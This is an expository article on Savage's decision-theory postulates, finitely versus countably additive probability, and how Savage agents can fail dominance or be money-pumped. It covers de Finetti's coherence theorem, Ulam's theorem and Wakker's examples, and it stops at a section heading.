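# Dominance failures and money pumps for expected-utility agents with finitely additive beliefs

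## Savage's agents, finitely additive probability and coherence

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it assigns a probability to each way things might turn out and a utility to each possible result, which measures how much the agent values that result. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its best-known foundation in *The Foundations of Statistics*. He assumed that an agent's preferences between options satisfy seven conditions, and derived both the probabilities and the utilities from those preferences.

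The seven conditions guarantee that the derived probability adds up over any finite number of mutually exclusive events, but not over infinitely many. Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, traced two kinds of paradox to this gap. The agent may be indifferent between two options even though one is better whatever happens, and it may accept each of a series of bets that together lose it money whatever happens. Philosophers and economists often defend expected utility by arguing that agents who violate it can be exploited. That defence is weaker if agents who follow it can be exploited too.

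### States, consequences and acts

Savage explained his terms with an omelet example that Gaifman and Liu reuse in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*. John's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl and left him to finish the omelet. A sixth egg on the table may be good or rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
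| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |

A state is a way the world might be, specified in every respect that bears on the decision. Here there are two states, one for each column. A consequence is what John receives, and an act assigns a consequence to every state, so each row of the table is an act. An event is a set of states. John has preferences among acts, and they depend on how likely he thinks a rotten egg is and how much he minds washing a saucer.

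Savage's framework contains many more acts than John would ever think of. Every set of states is an event and every function from states to consequences is an act, an assumption known as universal domain. John must even have a view on the act that yields a six-egg omelet when the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu object that he would then have to take seriously an outcome that would require a miracle. Savage needs such acts because he ranks consequences by comparing constant acts, which yield the same consequence in every state. He has less need to treat every set of states as an event. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) note in *Savage for dummies and experts* that his analysis also works on a σ-algebra, a collection of events closed under complements and countable unions. This matters because beliefs that meet Savage's conditions cannot be countably additive if every set of states is an event.

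Each of John's acts is simple, meaning it has only finitely many different consequences. An act whose prize grows with the number of coin tosses until the first heads is not simple, because that number has no upper limit.

### The seven postulates

An agent prefers an act f to an act g *given* an event E if it prefers f to g after both are changed to agree outside E. An event is null if changing an act on that event never affects the agent's preferences. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, give the example of a man who does not care what happens to his wealth after he dies. The events in which he dies are null for him, even though they are possible.

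In plain words, Savage's postulates are these:

- P1: The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- P2: If two acts have the same consequences on some event, what those shared consequences are makes no difference to which act the agent prefers. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- P3: The agent ranks consequences in the same order given any event that is not null.
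- P4: Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- P5: The agent strictly prefers some consequence to some other.
- P6: If the agent strictly prefers g to f, then for any consequence h it is possible to cut the states into finitely many events so small that putting h in place of what either act yields on any one of them leaves the preference as it was.
- P7: If, given an event B, the agent finds f no better than each of the consequences that g yields on B, then given B it finds f no better than g. The same holds with "no worse" in place of "no better".

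Pawitan and Lee illustrate P2 with a race between horses A, B and C. One bet pays $100 if A wins and another pays $100 if B wins. They then change both bets so that each also pays $100 if C wins. An agent that preferred the bet on A must still prefer it, because both bets pay the same if C wins.

P6 restricts both the agent's preferences and the set of states, which must be infinite. John's kitchen therefore has to include something like an infinitely long series of coin tosses before the theory applies to him. P6 also excludes consequences so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of them would overturn any preference.

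### The representation theorem

The postulates derive probabilities from preferences between bets. By P4, we can say that the agent thinks event A more likely than event B when it would rather bet on A. This only orders the events, and P6 turns the ordering into numbers. For every n, P6 lets us divide the states into n almost equally likely parts, meaning that any r of the parts together are never more likely than any r + 1 of them. Let k be the largest number of parts, in some such division, whose union is no more likely than A. As n grows, k/n converges, and its limit is the probability of A.

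The utility scale assigns 0 to a bad consequence and 1 to a good one. A consequence between them has utility 0.7 if the agent is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble that yields the good consequence with probability 0.7 and the bad one otherwise. An event with exactly the required probability always exists because the derived probability is convex-ranged, meaning that every event has a sub-event of each smaller probability.

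Postulates P1 to P6 are enough to give an expected-utility representation of preferences over simple acts. If an agent satisfies them, there is a unique convex-ranged, finitely additive probability P and a utility function U, unique up to the choice of zero and unit, such that the agent weakly prefers a simple act f to a simple act g exactly when the expected utility of f is at least that of g. The expected utility of an act that yields x₁ on E₁, x₂ on E₂ and so on up to xₙ on Eₙ is the finite sum P(E₁)U(x₁) + … + P(Eₙ)U(xₙ). An event is null exactly when its probability is zero.

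P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many consequences. Savage admitted that a limit to finitely many might seem "almost no requirement at all" in practice, since one can, for instance, round the length of a human life to the nearest second. This argument did not satisfy him, because the same reasoning would exclude infinite sets from all of applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu reply that a theory of rational belief is not applied mathematics and that it needs only simple acts.

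P7 also forces utility to be bounded, which Savage did not foresee in his first edition and Peter Fishburn later proved. Suppose utility had no upper bound. Choose disjoint events E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and let f yield on each Eₙ a consequence xₙ of utility at least 2ⁿ, with each xₙ better than the one before. (If any states are left over, they form a null event, and f can yield x₁ there.) For any N, let g agree with f on the first N events and yield x₁ everywhere else. Then g is simple, its expected utility is at least N, and by P7 the agent finds f at least as good as g. Since N is arbitrary, f is at least as good as every single consequence. Now let h be the same as f except that it yields x₂ instead of x₁ on E₁. The agent strictly prefers h to f, because E₁ has probability 1/2. But f is at least as good as every consequence of h, so by P7 f is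 at least as good as h, which is a contradiction. Utility therefore has an upper bound, and a symmetric argument shows that it has a lower one.

Pawitan and Lee state the full theorem as an equivalence. An agent that satisfies P1 to P7, which we call a Savage agent, maximises expected utility with a convex-ranged, finitely additive probability on all sets of states and a bounded, non-constant utility function. Conversely, any such probability and utility function together describe a Savage agent. To show that Savage agents can violate dominance or be money-pumped, it is therefore enough to give one such probability and utility function for which this happens.

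### Finite and countable additivity

A probability is finitely additive if P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B are disjoint. It follows that the probability of any finite union of disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. A probability is countably additive if, for every infinite sequence of disjoint events E₁, E₂, E₃, …, the probability of their union equals P(E₁) + P(E₂) + P(E₃) + …. The standard textbook axioms, which go back to Andrei Kolmogorov, include countable additivity. A probability that is finitely but not countably additive is called merely finitely additive.

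Savage left out countable additivity on purpose. He knew of no argument that required it, and Pawitan and Lee recall that Kolmogorov himself thought it almost impossible to explain what the axiom means empirically. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian statistician whose work Savage built on, objected more specifically that countable additivity forbids a fair lottery over all the positive integers. If every number has the same positive probability, the infinite sum exceeds 1, and if every number has probability zero, the sum is 0. A countably additive believer therefore has to assign, say, 99% of the probability to some finite set of numbers, whether or not there is any reason to favor those numbers.

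Finite additivity does allow a uniform lottery on the positive integers. Pawitan and Lee doubt this because they think a uniform distribution still needs a finite collection of integers, but Stinchcombe gives a standard construction that answers their objection. The states are the positive integers, and for each n, λₙ is the uniform distribution on the numbers from 1 to n, so λₙ(E) is the share of those n numbers that belong to E. The next step is to see how this share behaves as n grows.

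The share of even numbers among the first n numbers is 1/2 when n is even and 1/2 − 1/(2n) when n is odd, so it tends to 1/2. The share of multiples of 7 lies between 1/7 − 1/n and 1/7, so it tends to 1/7. The powers of 2 thin out quickly, with only 20 among the first million numbers, counting 1, and their share tends to 0. A finite set with k members has a share of at most k/n, which also tends to 0.

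Some sets have no limiting share. For example, one ninth of the first 999 numbers begin with the digit 1, but more than 55% of the first 1,999 do, and the share keeps swinging between roughly those values forever. The value for such a set has to be chosen. Alaoglu's theorem, a result from topology, guarantees a finitely additive assignment λ of values to all sets at once, in which each set's value is one that its share comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. The theorem proves that λ exists without giving a rule for its value on every set, and different choices produce different versions of λ. All versions agree wherever the share converges, so the evens get 1/2, the multiples of 7 get 1/7, and the powers of 2 and every finite set get 0.

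λ is merely finitely additive, since the single numbers have probability 0 each while the set of all numbers has probability 1. Every single number is thus a null event, though one of them is bound to be drawn. λ is also as finely divisible as Savage requires. Sorting the integers by their remainder on division by k produces k sets of probability 1/k each, for k as large as one likes, and where every set is an event this is enough to make λ convex-ranged. A Savage agent can therefore have λ as its beliefs.

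### Expectations under finite additivity

The expected utility of an act with infinitely many consequences is an integral. Since Savage's utilities are bounded, one needs to integrate only bounded functions, and for these finite additivity is enough. The method is to round the function to finitely many values, take the ordinary weighted sum, and refine the rounding. For a bounded function g on the positive integers,

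∫ g dλ = lim (k → ∞) Σᵢ (i/2ᵏ) · λ{n : i/2ᵏ ≤ g(n) < (i + 1)/2ᵏ}.

Each sum has finitely many terms because g is bounded. Rounding g down to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ changes it by less than 1/2ᵏ at every integer, so the integral changes by at most 1/2ᵏ. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2013), in *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations*, base the uniqueness of the result on the same fact, that functions differing by at most ε everywhere have expectations differing by at most ε.

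For example, let g(n) be the fractional part of n√2, which takes a different value at every integer. Hermann Weyl proved that these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so λ gives each of the 2ᵏ intervals probability 1/2ᵏ. The sum is 1/2 − 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, which is 7/16 for k = 3 and about 0.4995 for k = 10. As k grows, it approaches the integral, 1/2.

Integrals of this kind behave like ordinary ones in two ways. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, and a function that is nowhere smaller than another has an integral at least as large. But dominated convergence can fail, so when a sequence of functions converges, their integrals need not converge to the integral of the limit. Let gₘ equal 1 on the numbers below m and 0 elsewhere. Each gₘ has integral 0 because it is nonzero only on a finite set. At every integer, gₘ equals 1 for all large enough m, so the sequence converges to the constant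 function 1, whose integral is 1. Stinchcombe points out that this failure of dominated convergence is equivalent to the failure of countable additivity.

Boundedness matters here because, under finite additivity, probabilities may not determine the expectation of an unbounded variable. Schervish and colleagues consider a variable that takes the value k with probability 1/2ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its usual expectation is 2, but under finite additivity every number from 2 upwards is admissible, including infinity. Savage's agents avoid this indeterminacy because P7 ensures that their utilities are bounded.

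### Dominance, Dutch books and money pumps

One act pointwise dominates another if it gives a strictly better consequence in every state. It dominates *uniformly* if its utility is higher in every state by at least some fixed ε > 0. The two notions coincide when both acts are simple, since the smallest of finitely many positive differences is still positive. If the differences are all positive but get arbitrarily close to zero, the dominance is pointwise but not uniform.

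Savage's postulates guarantee that the agent strictly prefers the dominating act when both acts are simple. Two simple acts divide the states into finitely many events, and both acts are constant on each event. Finitely many null events cannot make up the whole set of states, so at least one of these events is not null. P3 implies that the agent strictly prefers the dominating act given that event and weakly prefers it given each of the others. Acts with infinitely many consequences may divide the states into infinitely many events that are all null, in which case the argument fails because there is no non-null event on which to apply P3.

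A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose in every state. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable when offered, that leaves the agent worse off in every state than if it had not traded. The main difference is that the agent can take all the bets of a Dutch book at once, whereas the trades of a money pump are offered in sequence, and the agent may learn something about the state between trades.

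### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti asked which beliefs leave an agent open to a Dutch book. For each uncertain quantity X, the agent names a fair price P(X) at which it is equally willing to buy or sell any amount of X. The fair price of a ticket that pays 1 if an event occurs and nothing otherwise is the agent's probability for that event. The prices are coherent if no finite combination of purchases and sales at those prices loses at least some fixed ε > 0 in every state. De Finetti's theorem states that the prices are coherent exactly when they are expectations under some finitely additive probability. He proved a version for events in 1931, and *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (2023) reconstructs that result. Frank Ramsey had reached the same idea independently in 1926.

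One half of the theorem says that if prices are expectations, no finite package of trades can lose at least some ε > 0 in every state. At such prices each trade has an expected gain of zero, and so does a finite package, because its expected gain is the sum of the expected gains of its trades. But a package that lost at least ε in every state would have an expected gain of −ε or less.

The other half is that all other prices can be exploited. Suppose A and B exclude each other, and an agent prices a ticket on A at 0.30, a ticket on B at 0.40 and a ticket on "A or B" at 0.80. A trader sells the agent the ticket on "A or B" and buys the other two from it. The agent pays 0.80 and receives 0.70, and the payouts cancel in every state, so it is certain to lose 0.10. Had it priced "A or B" at 0.60, the trader would have reversed every transaction. Similar trades exploit a negative price for an event,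 a price other than 1 for a certainty, and a price for X + Y that differs from the price of X plus the price of Y, so only expectations are safe from exploitation. De Finetti also showed that an agent with coherent prices for any collection of events can find at least one coherent price for each further event.

The theorem applies directly to Savage agents. If an agent's utility is linear in the sums at stake, its fair prices are its expectations, so no finite set of bets at those prices can make it lose at least a fixed ε in every state. The theorem does not distinguish between countably additive beliefs and merely finitely additive ones, so λ is as coherent as any other probability. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) presents it alongside the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, according to which market prices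 permit no riskless profit exactly when they too have the form of expectations.

The first of two restrictions in de Finetti's definition of coherence is the fixed margin ε. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) explain in *Dominating countably many forecasts* that he required agents to avoid only uniform dominance, rather than the more familiar pointwise kind, to allow preferences based on merely finitely additive expectations. An agent can therefore be coherent in his sense and still fail to prefer an act that is better in every state, if the differences shrink towards zero across states. It can even accept a single bet that loses in every state, if the losses also shrink towards zero.

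The second restriction is to finitely many bets. The proof needs it at the step where the expected gain of a package is equated with the sum of the expected gains of its parts. Finite additivity guarantees this equality for any finite number of bets, but an infinite sequence requires a convergence theorem of the kind that fails for λ. Every bet in an infinite sequence can therefore be fair, or even favourable, without the whole package being so. Schervish and colleagues report de Finetti's observation that an agent with merely finitely additive beliefs cannot always treat the sum of infinitely many fair bets as fair, because declining them all may be better by a fixed amount in every state.

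## Why Savage's axioms rule out countably additive beliefs

The uniform lottery λ shows that a Savage agent's beliefs may be merely finitely additive. Often they have to be, because the agent's probability must be convex-ranged and defined on every set of states. If there are only countably many states, no countably additive probability satisfies both conditions. If there are uncountably many, whether one does depends on which axioms of set theory one accepts.

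### Countably many states

A convex-ranged probability gives every state probability zero. Suppose a state s had probability 0.1. Convex range would then require a sub-event of {s} with probability 0.05, but the only sub-events are {s} itself, with probability 0.1, and the empty event, with probability 0. The same argument works for any positive number, so every state is null. If there are only countably many states, countable additivity fails, as it does for λ, because the probabilities of the single states add up to 0 instead of 1.

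Savage's postulates require infinitely many states, but Wakker (1993) shows in *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954* that countably many are enough. His states are the rational numbers between 0 and 1. The agent gives the rationals in any interval a probability equal to the interval's length, so those between 0.2 and 0.5 get 0.3. It then extends this assignment to all other sets of rationals. If the consequences are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the utility of each is the number itself, the agent satisfies all seven postulates.

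Some ordinary beliefs about countable sets therefore violate the postulates. Suppose the state is the number of tosses a fair coin needs to land heads. The natural probabilities, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, are countably additive, but they violate P6 because the event of heads on the first toss cannot be divided into less likely parts. Savage can accommodate them only by describing the states in more detail, for instance by adding where a spinner stops on a dial, which makes the number of states uncountable.

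### Uncountably many states

With uncountably many states, every state can have probability zero even if the probability is countably additive. For example, let the dial have circumference 1, and let the probability that the spinner stops in an arc be the arc's length. The difficulty is now that Savage requires every set of states to have a probability. Giuseppe Vitali proved in 1905 that some sets of points have no length if length must be countably additive and unchanged by rotation. Savage does not require the agent's probability to be unchanged by rotation, so a less symmetrical probability might still cover every set.

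In 1930 Stanisław Ulam excluded this for state spaces of the smallest uncountable size, which mathematicians write ℵ₁. One can arrange the members of such a set in an order in which each has only countably many predecessors, although the whole set is uncountable. Ulam proved that no countably additive probability on all subsets of such a set gives every member probability zero. The proof, which Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues (2023) present in *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle* in a more general form, uses a table of sets known as an Ulam matrix:

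1. For each member b, give its predecessors different whole numbers. There are enough numbers because b has only countably many predecessors.
2. For each member a and each number n, let B(n, a) be the set of all b that come after a and in whose numbering a has the number n.
3. For a fixed n, the sets B(n, a) are disjoint for different a, because no b gives the number n to two predecessors.
4. For a fixed a, the sets B(1, a), B(2, a), B(3, a), … together contain everything after a. They miss only countably many members, which together are null, so their union has probability 1. At least one of them must then have positive probability, since countably many null sets would have a null union.
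5. Every a therefore has a number n for which B(n, a) has positive probability. There are uncountably many a and only countably many numbers, so uncountably many a share the same n.
6. By step 3, this gives uncountably many disjoint sets of positive probability. For some k, more than k of them have a probability above 1/k, so their total exceeds 1, which is impossible.

The continuum hypothesis states that no set is larger than the integers and smaller than the real numbers. If it is true, the dial has ℵ₁ points, so Ulam's theorem applies to them.

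Ulam's theorem also applies indirectly to every other state space. Suppose an agent had countably additive, convex-ranged beliefs about all subsets of some set S. We could then divide S into two events of probability 1/2, divide each of those into two events of probability 1/4, and so on without end. Label each state with an infinite sequence of zeros and ones showing which half it fell into at each step. Each sequence is the binary expansion of a number between 0 and 1. The states with a given sequence have probability at most 1/2ᵏ for every k, and at most two sequences yield the same number, so each number has probability zero. The agent would therefore have a countably additive probability on all sets of numbers between 0 and 1 that gives each number probability zero, which contradicts Ulam's theorem. Wakker states that under the continuum hypothesis the probability in Savage's model cannot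 be countably additive.

The axiom of constructibility, which implies the continuum hypothesis, leads to the same conclusion. It states that every set is obtained in stages, each adding only sets definable from earlier ones. Stinchcombe credits Wakker with using it for this purpose. Shuo Li (2026), in *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts EU Maxima*, uses it in a joint proof with Jingni Yang. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the axiom of constructibility or the continuum hypothesis.

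### State spaces that allow countably additive beliefs

Savage cited Ulam's theorem as showing that no countably additive probability extends length to every set of real numbers. Liu (2020), in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, points out that this is inaccurate without the continuum hypothesis. Ulam also proved that if a countably additive probability on all subsets of some set gives every member probability zero, an extremely large cardinal number must exist. If this cardinal is measurable, a set of that size has such a probability with only the values 0 and 1. A Savage agent cannot have this probability as her beliefs, because they must be convex-ranged.

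There may also be a real-valued measurable cardinal no larger than the set of real numbers. If so, there is a countably additive, atomless probability on all sets of real numbers. Atomless means that every event of positive probability has a sub-event with a smaller positive probability. Wakker notes that countably additive probabilities are convex-ranged exactly when they are atomless, so this one is too. Together with any bounded, non-constant utility function, it therefore describes a Savage agent with countably additive beliefs about every set of states. Li lists a universal domain, expected utility and countable additivity as mathematically impossible to combine, which is true only if one assumes that no such cardinal exists.

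The usual axioms of set theory do not prove that such a probability exists, since they are compatible with the continuum hypothesis, which implies that none does. Nobody has derived a contradiction from assuming that one exists, but no explicit description of one is possible.

One can also weaken the axiom of choice, which Ulam's proof uses to number the predecessors of uncountably many members at once. In 1970 Robert Solovay described a model of set theory with a weaker form of choice in which every set of real numbers has a length. The model's consistency depends on that of another large cardinal. In this model length is a countably additive probability on every set of points on the dial, so Liu considers Savage's set-theoretic argument inconclusive. But the usual proof that λ exists also relies on choice, so adopting Solovay's model affects other parts of the theory too.

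### Null-cell partitions

A merely finitely additive probability can fall short of countable additivity by a little or a lot. The failure is most serious when an event of positive probability can be divided into countably many null events, called a null-cell partition of the event. Under λ, the single numbers form a null-cell partition of the integers. More generally, for any Savage agent with countably many states, the single states form a null-cell partition of the state space. The next section uses these partitions to construct an act that the agent considers no better than another, even though it gives a better outcome in every state.

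Some merely finitely additive beliefs have no null-cell partition. Take a number between 0 and 1, and let the events be the Borel sets, the sets obtained from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. For each n, an event occupies some share of the interval from 0 to 1/n. As with λ, there is a finitely additive probability w that gives each event a value its shares come arbitrarily close to infinitely often. Every interval from 0 to 1/n has probability 1 under w. Let P be the average of length and w. Under P, the interval from 0 to 1/n has probability 1/2 + 1/(2n), which never falls below 1/2, although no positive number belongs to all these intervals, so P is not countably additive. But an event is null under P exactly when its length is zero, and countably many events of length zero have a union of length zero, so no event has a null-cell partition.

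P is even convex-ranged. We can halve an event by taking half its length between 1/2 and 1, half its length between 1/3 and 1/2, and so on down to 0. The resulting subset has half the event's length and half its share of every interval from 0 to 1/n.

Li relies on an equivalence from Armstrong's *Strong singularity, disjointness, and strong finite additivity of finitely additive measures* (1988). A null-cell partition exists exactly when some countable collection of null events has a union of positive probability. One direction is immediate, because the cells of a null-cell partition are such a collection. For the other, let N₁, N₂, N₃, … be null events whose union has positive probability, and remove from each Nₙ whatever belongs to an earlier one. The remainders are disjoint, null because they are parts of null events, and have the same union. Armstrong calls a probability with such a partition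 "locally strongly finitely additive". Armstrong and Prikry had earlier studied the case in which the whole space divides into null sets, in *κ-finiteness and κ-additivity of measures on sets and left invariant measures on discrete groups* (1980).

Under the continuum hypothesis, every Savage agent with a universal domain has a null-cell partition. Ulam's proof needs countable additivity only in step 4, for the claim that a countable union of null sets is null. Finite additivity is enough for the rest, including the construction with zeros and ones. If an agent's null events were closed under countable unions, the proof would therefore lead to the same contradiction. Li and Yang reach this conclusion from constructibility, a stronger assumption that they also use to exclude measurable cardinals. The continuum hypothesis is enough because convex range already excludes probabilities with only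 the values 0 and 1. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, an ICML paper on the same construction, also presents the result as conditional and lists restrictions on acts, consequences or states that would block it.

### Savage's and de Finetti's reasons for finite additivity

Savage thought it "a little better not to assume countable additivity as a postulate" and preferred to add it as a special hypothesis where it was useful. He wanted every set of states to have a probability. Finite additivity always permits this, by de Finetti's result on pricing further events. Stinchcombe notes that de Finetti saw a serious objection to countable additivity in the fact that it leaves some sets without a probability.

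Liu replies that leaving those sets out loses very little, because the Borel sets already include every event that ordinary probability theory uses. The sets left out are the kind that appear in the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which one cuts a ball into finitely many pieces and reassembles them into two balls of the original size. Liu argues that theorists can understand what it would mean for an agent to draw every logical consequence of its beliefs, but have no comparable understanding of what it would mean to bet on one of these pieces. Stinchcombe observes that changing a permitted act at a single state produces another permitted act, so the restriction excludes only certain infinite patterns of consequences and never prevents an agent from getting what it wants in a particular state. Li nevertheless defends the universal domain, arguing that an artificial general intelligence should be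 able to evaluate all acts, though Savage's own results do not depend on that domain.

De Finetti's best-known reason for rejecting countable additivity is the fair lottery over the integers. A uniform distribution is acceptable on a finite set and on an interval, and he found it strange that a purely formal axiom should forbid one on a countably infinite set. Liu cites Colin Howson and Peter Urbach's reply that any actual process for choosing an integer favors the small ones. For example, hardly anyone could have picked 2⁷⁷²³²⁹¹⁷ − 1, which has more than 23 million digits, before mathematicians identified it as a prime in 2017. This shows that nobody can run the lottery, but not that it is wrong to regard all the integers as equally likely.

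Liu adds that Savage is in a poor position to appeal to the lottery, because he called it "flagrantly ad hoc" to postulate that the states divide into equally likely events. But Savage was refusing to require such beliefs, and the lottery argument is only that they should be allowed. A better objection is that Savage's theory also excludes some beliefs. On a countable state space, it forces every agent to give each state probability zero, even an agent who would rather assign 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

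Seidenfeld and colleagues defend finite additivity with a case in which no countably additive probability exists. The events are the sentences that "and", "or" and "not" form from infinitely many sentence letters. Suppose a separate fair coin toss determines whether each letter is true. Divide the letters into blocks of four, five, six and so on, and consider the conjunction of the letters in each block. These conjunctions have probabilities 1/16, 1/32, 1/64, …, which add up to 1/8. Yet the only sentence that follows from each of them is a tautology, because a sentence contains finitely many letters and some block contains none of its letters. Among these events, their union is therefore the certain event, with probability 1 instead of at most 1/8. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that every probability on these sentences fails countable additivity. The case does not directly support Savage,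 whose events include all countable unions. Once the infinite disjunction is itself an event, it can have a probability of at most 1/8, and the coin-toss probability is countably additive again.

Preferences that satisfy P1 to P7 need not yield countably additive beliefs. To guarantee them, one has to add a further continuity condition, such as Villegas's. De Finetti thought a betting argument for countable additivity would be circular, because only someone who already accepts countable additivity has reason to regard an infinite combination of fair bets as fair.

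### The case for countable additivity

Much of modern probability theory, including the strong law of large numbers in its usual form, depends on countable additivity. Critics of the axiom want a reason to accept it that concerns rational belief. They also suspect that any such reason would support full additivity, which extends the rule to unions of any size and is too strong. Full additivity would rule out the spinner, because each point on the dial has probability zero and the whole dial has probability 1.

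*Why Countable Additivity?* (Easwaran 2013) offers two arguments meant to support countable additivity but not full additivity. One concerns bets that the agent strictly prefers to accept. If its beliefs are not countably additive, countably many such bets can together guarantee it a loss. Each bet must include a small bonus to make it strictly favorable, but bonuses of 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on total only 1/4, which may be less than the loss. A similar argument for full additivity would need uncountably many bonuses, and uncountably many positive amounts always have an infinite sum.

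Seidenfeld and colleagues object that there is no reason to require an agent to accept infinitely many favorable bets but not infinitely many fair ones. There is some reason, because an agent is indifferent to a fair bet and so gives up nothing by its own standards if it declines. Their other objection is more serious. If some bets are called off when a condition is not met, infinitely many favorable bets can produce a sure loss even for countably additive beliefs, unless those beliefs are fully additive. This objection depends on Lester Dubins's theory of conditional probability, which Easwaran does not accept.

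Easwaran's other argument relies on his Comparative Principle instead of betting. The principle states that one probability cannot make every cell of a partition more likely than another probability does. De Finetti's lottery violates it when paired with a lottery whose winning number is the number of tosses a fair coin needs to land heads. Every number has probability 0 in de Finetti's lottery and a positive probability in the coin lottery, such as 1/128 for the number 7. All ticket holders would want to switch to the coin lottery, although exactly one ticket wins in either case. Easwaran concludes that de Finetti's lottery is not a genuine probability. The principle does not exclude the spinner, because no probability can give each of uncountably many points a positive value.

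Seidenfeld and colleagues answer that the principle requires more when there are enough events. If the events include the sets in an Ulam matrix, countable additivity leads to full additivity, and all the probability falls on countably many states. This is a problem for anyone who wants both the principle and a universal domain, but it does not affect the spinner when the events are the Borel sets.

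They also consider Easwaran's suggestion that a possible event of probability zero is more likely than an impossible one. Suppose a coin is tossed and a spinner then picks a number between 0 and 1. For each number y, group the outcome "heads and y" with "tails and y/2" and "tails and y/2 + 1/2". Each outcome then belongs to exactly one group. Someone certain of heads regards one outcome in each group as possible, and someone certain of tails regards two as possible. If all the numbers are equally likely, every group is more likely for the person certain of tails. The principle would then rule out the spinner too, so Easwaran's argument requires nothing stronger than countable additivity only if "more likely" means a higher numerical probability.

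Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, argues that if each of countably many events has probability 1, so does their conjunction. This rule is weaker than countable additivity. He argues for it on the grounds that deduction should preserve certainty. In ordinary first-order logic, whatever follows from infinitely many premises follows from finitely many of them, so finite additivity is enough to preserve certainty, but it is not enough once propositions can be infinitely long. In de Finetti's lottery, the agent is certain of each number that it will not win, but is also certain that some number will win.

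The same reasoning seems to count against the spinner, since for each point the agent is certain that the spinner will not stop exactly there. Howson answers that people measure a position only to within some interval, and that an interval divides into at most countably many smaller ones. His rule therefore depends on an assumption about what people can observe as well as on the idea that deduction preserves certainty. He leaves open whether to adopt full countable additivity.

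An event has probability 1 exactly when its complement is null, so Howson's rule holds exactly when every countable union of null events is null. By Armstrong's equivalence, the rule excludes exactly the beliefs that have a null-cell partition. It permits the average of length and w, even though that average is not countably additive. But with a universal domain, every Savage agent violates the rule if there are countably many states or if the continuum hypothesis is true.

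## Indifference between an act and one that is better in every state

If the states divide into infinitely many null events, a Savage agent may be indifferent between an act and another that is slightly better on every one of those events. The simplest example uses the uniform lottery λ on the positive integers and an agent whose utility equals the money it receives.

### Wakker's example

One act pays 1/n dollars if the number n comes up, and another pays 1/(n + 1) dollars, so the first pays more at every number. If 1 comes up, they pay $1 and $0.50, and if 9 comes up, they pay about $0.11 and $0.10.

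The first act pays more than one cent only at the numbers from 1 to 99. This finite set has probability zero under λ, so the act's expected value is at most one cent. The same reasoning works for any positive amount, so the expected value is 0. The second act always pays something, but less than the first, so its expected value is also 0. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two acts, and between either act and receiving nothing.

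In larger and larger finite lotteries, the first act's expected advantage approaches zero. If the numbers from 1 to N are equally likely, its advantages are 1 − 1/2, 1/2 − 1/3 and so on up to 1/N − 1/(N + 1). They add up to 1 − 1/(N + 1), so their average is 1/(N + 1). That is about a tenth of a cent when N is a thousand and a ten-thousandth of a cent when N is a million. An agent strictly prefers the first act in every such lottery, but under λ the expected advantage is zero. If n is instead the number of tosses a fair coin needs to land heads, the two acts have expected values of about 69 and 39 cents.

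Stinchcombe credits this pair of acts to Wakker. In 1962, Ernest Adams had already compared a payment that shrinks along a list of the rational numbers with no payment. Stinchcombe adds that the example still works if utility is any continuous, strictly increasing function of money, and if λ is replaced by any probability that gives every finite set probability zero. Every Savage agent with countably many states has such a probability.

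### Wakker's theorem

Failures of this kind are normal for Savage agents. Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, proved that they occur whenever the agent's utilities are rich enough (for instance, if they include an interval) and its probability is, "loosely speaking", constructive. The second condition appears to exclude the countably additive probabilities on all sets of states, which may exist but nobody can describe explicitly.

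One act strictly stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed any given level of utility, and more likely to exceed some level. The act that pays 1/n strictly dominates receiving nothing in this sense, yet the agent is indifferent between them. The act exceeds 0 with probability 1, while receiving nothing exceeds 0 with probability 0, and both exceed any positive level with probability 0.

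Indifference between Wakker's two acts violates strict statewise monotonicity, the condition that an agent strictly prefers an act that is better in every state. It does not violate strict stochastic dominance, because both acts exceed 0 with probability 1 and exceed any given positive amount with probability 0.

The reason for the stochastic failure is easiest to see from another formula for expected utility. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the expected utility of an act f is

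∫₀¹ P(U(f) > t) dt,

the area under the graph of the probability that f exceeds t. A difference at a single value of t adds no area. With countably additive beliefs, a difference at one level always extends to slightly higher levels, because the event that f exceeds t is the union of the events that it exceeds t + 1/2, t + 1/3, t + 1/4 and so on. With merely finitely additive beliefs, the difference may exist at one level only. In his note on misunderstandings about Savage, Wakker concludes that finitely additive probabilities call for a different definition of stochastic dominance.

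Weak dominance always holds. If f is at least as good as g in every state, f's expected utility is at least as high, so the agent never strictly prefers g. Wakker confirms that the strict dominance conditions hold for acts with finitely many consequences.

### The general theorem

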